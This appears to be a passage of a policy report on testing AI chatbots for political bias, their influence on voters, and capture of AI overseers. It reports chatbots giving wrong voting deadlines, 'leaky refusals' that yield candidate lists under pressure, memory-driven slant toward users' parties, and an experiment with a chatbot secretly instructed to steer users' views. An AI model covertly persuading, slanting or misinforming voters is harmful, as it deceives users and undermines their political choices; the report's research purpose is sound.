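In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt while the others had theirs, and Anthropic had found that a system prompt could change the results noticeably.

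Scores have since risen. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, it reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23 out of 1,350. Most of the gain came from requests to write humorous political stories or persuade the user of a position.

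The test is broad, but each request is separate, so it can't detect a slant that develops over a long conversation. It also gives every topic equal weight, so a model could treat one side badly on immigration during a campaign about immigration and lose no more points than it would for doing the same on an obscure topic.

### The lean that a 95% score can hide

A more serious problem is that the score doesn't show which side got the better answers. Suppose two models each take a test of 1,000 pairs, and each has 950 even pairs and 50 uneven ones:

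| | Model with balanced errors | Model with one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 950 | 950 |
| Better answer for the Democratic side | 25 | 40 |
| Better answer for the Republican side | 25 | 10 |
| Even-handedness score | 95% | 95% |
| Net lean | None | 3 points towards Democrats |

Both models score 95%, but one favours Democrats in four out of five uneven pairs. If each uneven pair were equally likely to favour either party, a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 tests. The real odds would be less extreme, because several pairs can share a topic and so aren't fully independent. A Republican would still have good reason to object to the one-sided model.

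The score can also rank a more partisan model above a less partisan one. A model with 900 even pairs that favored each side equally often in the rest would have no net lean, but it would score 90%, below the one-sided model's 95%.

The even pairs can also contain some lean. If the grader gave every pair a 60% probability that the two answers are similar, 30% that the Democratic one is better and 10% that the Republican one is better, every pair would pass and the model would score 100% despite a small, consistent lean.

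Anthropic could fix most of this easily. Its grader already rates which answer is better, so the company would only have to publish which side the uneven results favour on each topic, along with the average probabilities. Outsiders could do the same for any model they can run, because Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions. A balanced total still wouldn't prove that every topic is fair, because a model might favour Democrats on guns and Republicans on taxes.

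### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI grades answers one at a time instead of in pairs. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. One version is neutral, two are mildly slanted (one liberal, one conservative), and two are emotionally charged, again one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and includes the question of why the country doesn't use the military.

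The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five problems in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. In the worst cases, OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is neutral.

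OpenAI did publish one result about direction, finding that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. A single average would have hidden this difference.

The estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 answers show bias covers all ChatGPT answers, including recipes and computer code, so bias could be much more common among political answers. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, as many as 1% of the political answers could be biased. At the estimated rate, a billion answers could include up to 100,000 biased ones. OpenAI cited the same evaluation in its 2026 election statement but gave no newer score there.

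### Why refusals count against a model

Both companies count refusals against a model, even though Fisher and colleagues list refusal as one way to approximate neutrality and rate it as fair. One reason is that a model that refused everything could otherwise get a perfect score, as in Anthropic's election compliance test.

Refusals can also be one-sided, which is a plain form of partisan bias. The published averages don't show which side was refused more often here either. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of Anthropic's political requests, or about 57 of 2,700. If all 57 came from one side, the model would have refused about 4% of that side's requests and none of the other's.

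Refusals have drawbacks even when they are evenly distributed. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal could keep members of a minority group from learning their rights. Companies also have a commercial reason to penalise refusals, since customers dislike them.

But voters should sometimes want a chatbot to decline to pick a side, and few people who worry about AI in elections would prefer one that tells everyone how to vote. The tests allow for this to some extent. OpenAI penalises refusals only when they lack a valid reason under its own behaviour rules, and Anthropic doesn't count caveats or warnings as refusals. A model that declines to choose a candidate can probably still do well if it explains where the candidates stand.

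The exemption for valid reasons is a weakness because each company decides which reasons are valid. When ChatGPT refuses to write a mass fundraising email, it is following OpenAI's rule on scaled campaign messaging. A bias test that exempts such refusals won't show whether ChatGPT refuses one party's campaigns more often than the other's. To find out, testers would have to send matching campaign requests for candidates of both parties and count the refusals for each.

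### What readers perceive as slanted

Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked people, rather than an AI model, to judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises their study. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

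The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of this result. Many Democrats also saw a slant towards their own side, so a company can't easily blame the finding on Republicans' distrust of technology firms. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

Perceived slant is closer to the appearance of bias than to partisan bias itself, since readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Such mistakes probably explain little of the perceived slant here, because the questions mostly concerned values rather than settled facts. Hall planned further tests on questions with clear factual answers and thought people might see bias even in a plain statement of facts. The business school also warned that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, much as Fisher and colleagues had argued about silence.

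The Post modelled its June 2026 test on these researchers' questions. It counted left-leaning and right-leaning arguments and found that Gemini offered both in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as an alternative to "woke" AI, still gave left-leaning arguments more often on average. Schaul disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model was rated the most one-sided of those described.

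Researchers in Sweden reached a different result before the country's 2026 parliamentary election. They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues and collected just over 148,000 texts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared it with the parties' positions. No party clearly benefited, and the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for neutral, balanced texts, while Grok differed from the rest on migration, crime and gender.

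The studies used different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a verdict on bias can depend heavily on the country. An answer that supports publicly funded health care for everyone might seem left-wing in the United States and unremarkable in Sweden. A test that measures bias from the midpoint between the parties will therefore give a different result whenever the parties change their positions, even if the model's answers stay the same.

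Questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree with short statements may also reveal a tendency that the model would compensate for in an ordinary conversation, which makes them poor evidence of what voters read. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a commenter noted that one such test placed GPT 5.6 furthest left of all models and OpenAI's GPT-4o among the most moderate.

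### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

Most tests send questions through an API, a connection for software developers, so they miss much of what shapes answers in a consumer product. ChatGPT has its own standing instructions, can search the web and may remember earlier conversations. Even with memory turned off, a model often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service.

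In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT with 160 of its users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers didn't share with ChatGPT, and then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

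Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference would appear even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore checked whether answers with and without memory differed more than repeated answers under the same setting. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being shown which answers had used memory.

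They did, by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically vary.) With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican. The average effects are small, but individual answers changed more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer was rated −3.

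The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chatbot almost never endorses candidates, even if its answers lean towards what each user already believes.

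This departs from uniform neutrality, and an ordinary paired-prompt test would miss it because the test questions include no information about the user. The average across all users could miss it too, since the shifts for Democrats and Republicans would partly cancel out. Some of the shift may be useful. If ChatGPT remembers that a voter is a nurse, it may give that voter a more helpful answer about hospital funding. Tailoring becomes a problem when the model leaves out what the nurse would want to know about the other candidate.

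The sample was small, and people willing to install the extension may differ from other users. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before sharing it. But the researchers compared answers from the same accounts, so differences between Democrats' and Republicans' habits can't easily explain the memory effect.

Web search is another source of slant, and OpenAI left it out of its bias test. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. NewsGuard found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding unreliable sources, and a citation doesn't prove that the answer itself was slanted. But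 a model could treat both parties fairly in its own words and still base its account of a Senate race on a campaign network's material.

### AI models as judges

This testing produces more text than people can easily read. One run of Anthropic's test yields 2,700 answers, and companies want to repeat it for every new model. AI judges are cheap and quite consistent. In Anthropic's check of 250 prompts per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

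The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs are even. If two judges each rated a random 90% of the pairs as even, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. It was 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.76 between Sonnet and another Claude model, Opus 4.1, so some of the agreement may come from tendencies that models from the same company share.

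Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude marked as uneven. In these pairs, either one answer said little more than that the issue was complicated, or one side's answer was noticeably more persuasive. The gap between the two judges was largest for Llama 4, so that model's low score partly reflects the choice of judge. The judges were in effect applying different standards, because a vague reply may satisfy someone who wants the model to stay out of politics but not someone who wants it to help both sides equally.

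Two AI judges can also agree and both be wrong. If they learned from similar text to treat one party's vocabulary as ordinary and the other's as loaded, they would overlook the same slant. OpenAI's grader found little bias in OpenAI's models, while thousands of Americans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall perceived a good deal. Different questions and models could explain some of this gap, but the gap is still a good reason to check AI judges against people from both parties. It also doesn't help public confidence that OpenAI's model graded OpenAI's answers and Claude graded Claude's.

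The Princeton study handled these problems better. It used judges from two companies and hid the memory setting from them. A judge that consistently rated answers half a point too Republican would have done so with memory on and off, so the error would largely cancel out when the two settings were compared. The error would still distort an estimate of whether ChatGPT leans towards one party overall.

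Testers can check a judge for partisan bias with pairs of speeches that differ only in the party and policies they support. Panels from both parties would first confirm that the speeches in each pair are equally good, and then the judge would score them. If it repeatedly scores the Democratic version higher, testers should correct or replace it before using it to grade anyone's model.

### What a credible shared test would need

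A shared test would have to include the products voters use, with web search and memory on, as well as the bare models. Testers could create accounts with different histories and recruit volunteers as the Princeton researchers did. They should also ask the same questions from new accounts, to separate a model's general lean from its adjustment to each user.

A test of political neutrality should report equal treatment, approval from both sides, accuracy and refusals separately, because a combined score would let a company make up for poor accuracy with politeness. For factual questions, reviewers from both parties could agree in advance on what evidence would settle the answer, and the test would not penalise a model for reporting that evidence. For other questions, the published results should show which side got better answers on each topic, and how Democratic and Republican readers rated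 a sample of the answers.

Anthropic published its prompts, which lets others check its work but also lets any company train a model to do well on them. The organizers of a shared test could publish some questions and keep the rest secret until after an election. They should have both AI judges from rival companies and human readers from both parties assess the answers, and publish the cases on which these judges and readers disagree.

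The test would also have to grow as the models improve. Mythos 5.1 produced about 23 uneven pairs, and with that few, chance alone would give a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 8 about one time in five. To distinguish a real lean from chance, testers would need several thousand more pairs or harder ones, and they would have to decide before seeing the results how large a lean a company must correct.

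## How much do chatbots and company rules affect voters?

Strict duties on AI companies are easier to justify if a few chatbots can decide elections. Leaving the rules to the companies looks reckless if a slanted chatbot changes several votes in a hundred, but if it changes almost nobody's vote, there is little reason to accept the costs and political interference that a duty to keep chatbots politically balanced could bring. The effect depends on how many people ask chatbots about elections, how often the answers lean the same way, and how much those answers change what people do.

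### How many Americans asked

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. That is about 21 million adults, or roughly one in six chatbot users. The 8% figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people between October 12 and 18.

A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the share at 40%. The Algorithms+Elections Project, which cites both figures, attributes the gap to how surveyors ask the question. A voter who asked ChatGPT whether tariffs had raised prices might not call that election information. Someone who read an AI summary above Google's search results might not say they had used a chatbot, and 65% of Americans see such summaries at least sometimes.

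Pew also finished its survey more than two weeks before the vote, and some people who truthfully answered no in mid-October probably asked a chatbot about their ballot in the first days of November. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on election day.

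These shares of conversations also understate the share of people who ask about elections. If someone uses Claude 200 times in an autumn and asks about a Senate race once, only 0.5% of their conversations are about the election, but that one answer could still affect their vote.

### What they asked for

Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of queries to Grok and donated ChatGPT conversations were political. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that factual questions far outnumbered requests for a judgement, and Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes the same pattern. In Anthropic's September sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 25 of 250,000 conversations (0.01%).

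Those few requests can produce very direct advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude told her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and both women advanced to the general election. Claude followed the voter's stated aim and did not impose a party on her, but it did choose between two candidates she was considering.

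Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and may have no party label to guide them, so a chatbot could influence them more there than in a presidential race. A company that checks for slant only in answers about famous politicians would miss the contests where its model may influence voters most.

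### Persuasion when people agree to talk

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to have a political conversation and then measure how their views change. In an early one, by Potter and colleagues (2024), 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three language models. Although nobody had instructed the models to persuade anyone, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two voters in a hundred switching sides. The study compared the same people before and after the chat, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the election for several minutes.

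A study by Lin and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature*, used a stronger design. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of support, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a brief conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a television ad. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris.

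Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The models persuaded mainly by including many factual claims in their answers, and the more persuasive versions tended to make more false claims. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, far more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. Between 36% and 42% of the original change remained a month later, so a conversation in early October could still have some effect on election day.

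Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI made participants noticeably more likely to take actions such as signing a real petition. But its effects on opinions did not predict its effects on actions, so researchers can't safely estimate changes in votes from changes in opinion.

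### Eight weeks of hidden steering

All of these experiments ensure that participants have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people can use a chatbot without discussing politics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

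The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, users in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

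| | Hidden steering for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a ballot measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Hidden steering had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. The mentions were also weak. A typical one was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

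Users in the steered group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study. This gives some support to the argument that competition restrains companies that slant their chatbots. But the differences were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, and a user who vaguely senses bias may not know which answers to distrust.

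Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a polarised election, where most people's opinions are firmer than their opinions of basic income. But the experiment may understate the danger in other ways. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. They also told the chatbot to be restrained and to wait for an opening. A voter who asks it to compare two candidates gives it that opening, and the whole answer can then be slanted.

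The timing of a steered conversation might also matter. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. The researchers warn against treating this difference as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group. But it is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding in Britain that effects fade over time, and it suggests that answers given in the last days of a campaign deserve the most scrutiny.

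### Wrong deadlines

A chatbot can also keep someone from voting by giving them the wrong date. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions taken from Google's search suggestions, covering 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

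In a test reported by NPR, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

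Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared those results with results from Claude's website and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since the banner that sends voters to TurboVote appears only in its own product. But a voter may reach Claude through another company's app that has no such banner. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

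Other tests found fewer mistakes. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton found that most answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. States United found no factual errors early in the year. The tests used different questions, states and dates, so an average would mean little.

Greene found that chatbots were less accurate when asked questions in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Even without a political motive, such failures could hurt one party more than another, because the voters they hinder may not divide evenly between the parties.

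### Leaky refusals and voting advice

NPR also ran its own test of whether chatbots would choose candidates. The results appeared in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the midterms. The reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. They asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five state races.

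All five chatbots declined at first. When the reporters added that they were in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates within two or three prompts, but none gave the independent a list. Grok began with "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for" and then supplied "a simple, quick list", according to Bot Mutiny. Tim Chambers, whose firm ran the nonprofit's test, called such answers "leaky refusals".

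OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. The Princeton study supports the second point, since its judges found almost no outright endorsements. Anthropic argued that Claude's two lists merely applied the criteria in the prompts, and said it had since updated Claude's instructions on voting advice. Its argument is fair if the lists were correct, because someone who opposes gun regulations and asks which candidates agree is asking a factual question, and a complete answer will often name only one party.

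Before the Netherlands' general election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and compared their advice with that of established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the voter's views. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. Several smaller parties almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs.

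A test for left-wing or right-wing bias could miss this pattern, because the errors went in both directions and hurt parties that belonged to neither pole. American general elections have fewer parties that could lose out this way, but the same pattern could appear in a crowded primary, with chatbots sending voters to the two candidates who get the most coverage.

Brazil's electoral court adopted rules for the October 2026 election that bar AI providers from recommending candidates to voters. But "recommending" is hard to define. If it includes producing lists like the ones NPR obtained, a chatbot can't tell a voter which candidates share a stated position, which is one of the most useful things it could do. A ban only on explicit instructions to vote for someone would miss slant in what an answer emphasises, which is where the Princeton study found most of ChatGPT's slant.

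### An estimate of votes moved

These figures allow a rough estimate for one congressional district. Suppose that 300,000 people vote there and that they use chatbots as often as other adults. The number of votes that slanted answers switch is then

votes switched = voters × share who use AI for election information × share of those who get answers slanted the same way × share of those who change their vote.

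| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for election information | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| Get answers slanted towards the same candidate | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Change their vote as a result | 1% | 2% | 21% |
| Votes switched | 60 | 600 | 25,200 |
| Change in the winning margin | 120 votes, or 0.04 points | 1,200 votes, or 0.4 points | 50,400 votes, or 16.8 points |

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one.

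The 8% and 40% come from the two surveys, and 20% is a value between them. The figures in the second row are guesses. They represent a slant in one popular product, in products used by half of these voters, or in all products at once. The 1% and 21% are the two ballot-measure results from Velez and colleagues. The 2% matches the shift that Potter and colleagues saw. It also matches the effect of hidden steering on the users it reached, since the average effect was 1 point, the steering reached 51% of users, and 1 divided by 0.51 is about 2.

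The high case is an upper limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that every AI company favours the same candidate and that every user hears an open argument for that candidate. It also assumes that people abandon a party as easily as they change their opinion on basic income, and that none of the effect fades. The true effect could also be smaller than the low case, because the confidence interval for hidden steering includes zero.

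Hidden steering could also reach people who never ask about elections. About half of adults use chatbots. If a company served half of those users, steered all of them and changed 1% of their votes, it would switch 300,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 750 votes, close to the middle case.

A change of 0.4 points matters only in a very close race. Three House races in 2024 were closer than that, two in California and one in Iowa, though reversing them would not have changed which party held the majority. A television ad with the same effect would worry people less, because the other side can buy one too. The other side has no such way to offset a chatbot's slant, which would push voters in the same direction in every district. However, the Princeton study found slant towards each user's own party, which would mostly reinforce votes that people already intended to cast.

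Errors could matter as much as slant. In the same district, 8% of voters is 24,000 people. If each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 1,400 people would get an answer that could make them lose their vote. If one in ten of them acted on it without checking, the district would lose about 140 votes across both parties, which is more than the number switched in the low case.

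The evidence so far supports some rules better than others. A duty to give correct voting information addresses a harm that testers have repeatedly measured, and compliance is easy to check. Openly persuasive chatbots have large effects per conversation, which is a reason to require them to disclose whom they work for. The case for a broad duty of balance depends on the middle and upper parts of the table, where the assumptions are weakest.

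### What campaigns lose without the tools

Company rules can also influence an election by preventing a campaign from using AI to write emails or run a chatbot. There is much less evidence on this, and it comes mainly from studies of campaigning in general, which don't compare campaigns with and without AI tools.

Studies of campaign persuasion suggest that a challenger who couldn't send mass emails would lose few persuaded votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were, on average, no more persuasive than its untailored ones. If a challenger emailed 5,000 people, all of them read the emails and one in a hundred switched, the challenger would gain 50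 votes, but most people don't read campaign emails.

But campaigns also use email to raise money and remind supporters to vote. Neither study measures those benefits, so the count of persuaded voters may understate what a campaign loses.

A public chatbot could be the more valuable tool. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that even a large number of volunteers couldn't fully replace it. If 1,000 undecided voters talked to the challenger's chatbot, the estimate's 2% and 21% rates would give 20 or 210 votes. Attracting that many undecided voters would be hard, because the people most willing to use a candidate's chatbot are probably supporters already. OpenAI's ban on such chatbots therefore prevents a form of persuasion that could be strong but may reach very few people.

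### The study that would settle it

The best way to measure the effect of slanted answers would be a randomised experiment during a real campaign, inside a chatbot that millions of people use. Meta's 2020 experiment on political ads, run with outside academics, shows that a company can run such a study. The researchers should try to remove slant rather than add it, because secretly steering voters towards a candidate would be indefensible.

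Volunteers would agree in advance to use one of two versions of the chatbot without knowing which. One group would keep the ordinary product, while the other would get answers that reviewers from both parties had helped make more even-handed, with memory switched off for political questions. The company would record how often each person asked about politics and how much the answers differed between the groups. The researchers would then ask the volunteers how they voted and check turnout against public voter records, which show who voted but not for whom.

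The experiment would have to be large. Velez and colleagues estimated their ballot-measure effect with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 1.36 points. A study with that precision can reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more (2.8 × 1.36). Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 14.5 times as many people (3.8 squared). That is about 37,000 people, almost exactly the number of Facebook users in the 2020 experiment, instead of 2,566. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would take 100 times as many people as that, so even a study of 37,000 could not rule out a slant large enough to decide the closest races.

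The researchers should oversample voters whose ballots include judicial races and ballot measures, because people most often want help deciding on those, and should include at least one primary. They should also control the analysis and publish it whatever it shows. They would need a second experiment to measure the effect of denying campaigns AI tools. A company with a ban could offer exemptions by lottery to willing local campaigns from both parties, then compare money, turnout and votes between the campaigns that received exemptions and those that didn't.

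## Whether companies, parties or governments can take control of the overseer

Whoever reviews an AI company's political rules has power that others will want. The company would like lenient rulings, the party in government would like flattering answers about its record, and both large parties might like voters to hear less about smaller ones. An overseer is *captured* when it serves those it oversees, or another faction, instead of the public. A captured overseer could do more harm than no overseer, because people would trust a biased decision more if a supposedly independent reviewer had approved it.

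### How industries acquire their regulators

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and rejected the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railways, to 7,000. A 14,000-pound load did the same damage to the road in either case.

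An industry gets favours from government by giving a political party the "votes and resources" it needs, as Stigler put it. In return, the industry most often wants protection from new rivals. A strict rule can therefore help the companies it appears to restrain. Google could easily afford an annual audit of its chatbot's political answers, but a start-up might not be able to.

Stigler took the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones from another economist, Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a lax rule is worth $50 million to one AI company and costs 250 million adults 40 cents each, or $100 million in total. Although the public loses more than the company gains, the company will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting it to save 40 cents.

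Stigler probably claimed too much. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses, and he conceded that regulation heavily burdens some industries, such as whiskey. His practical advice holds up better. He thought lecturing regulators about their duty was useless, and recommended changing who supports them politically and rewarding them for something other than serving the industry.

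### When an overseer can be bought

Laffont and Tirole turned this idea into a simple condition in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version 1991). In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to investigate a company. The agency can report or hide any damaging evidence it finds, but it can't invent evidence.

The company gains from the agency's silence and can offer something in return, such as a future job. Such rewards are wasteful. A secret payment may lead to prosecution, and a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. Each dollar of benefit to the agency therefore costs the company 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. The agency will report honestly if

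(1 + λ) × (pay for reporting − pay for silence) ≥ the company's gain from silence.

Suppose a reviewer discovers that OpenAI has suspended one party's campaigns more often than the other's for the same conduct, and that publishing this would cost the company $10 million. If λ is 1, the company has to spend two dollars to give the reviewer one, so it would offer at most $5 million for silence. The reviewer will resist only if staying silent means losing at least that much in pay. No overseer could offer a bonus that large for honesty, so it has to change the other parts of the condition. It can raise λ by barring reviewers from working for the company for several years afterwards. It can also make a reviewer's silence worth less to the company, for instance by giving two unconnected reviewers the same files, so that bribing only one would achieve little.

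Laffont and Tirole's main conclusion is that governments should respond to the threat of capture by reducing how much anyone can gain from it. They assume, however, that the legislature wants what is best for the public, and they call this assumption an oversimplification. If the governing party itself wants the evidence hidden, paying the agency more won't help.

### Capture without a bribe

An overseer may also serve a company's interests without receiving any favour. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator that has to produce information at its own expense. The company offers it a less accurate version for free. The regulator saves money and the company keeps some of its secrets, without any need for a deal between them.

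One example is the US agency for workplace safety. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered roughly doubled to 115 million, while its staff shrank from 2,300 to 2,100. In 1974 the agency relied on an estimate by industry consultants that a rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, would cost $1 billion. The rule actually cost less than $300 million.

An AI overseer with a small budget would be tempted to rely on tests designed by the companies it oversees. Anthropic, for example, has published a test of political even-handedness. A regulator could adopt it to save the cost of designing its own, then report that Claude had scored 95%, even though the score doesn't show which party got the better answers. Anthropic would have done nothing improper by sharing its test, but the regulator would still be judging Claude by Anthropic's criteria.

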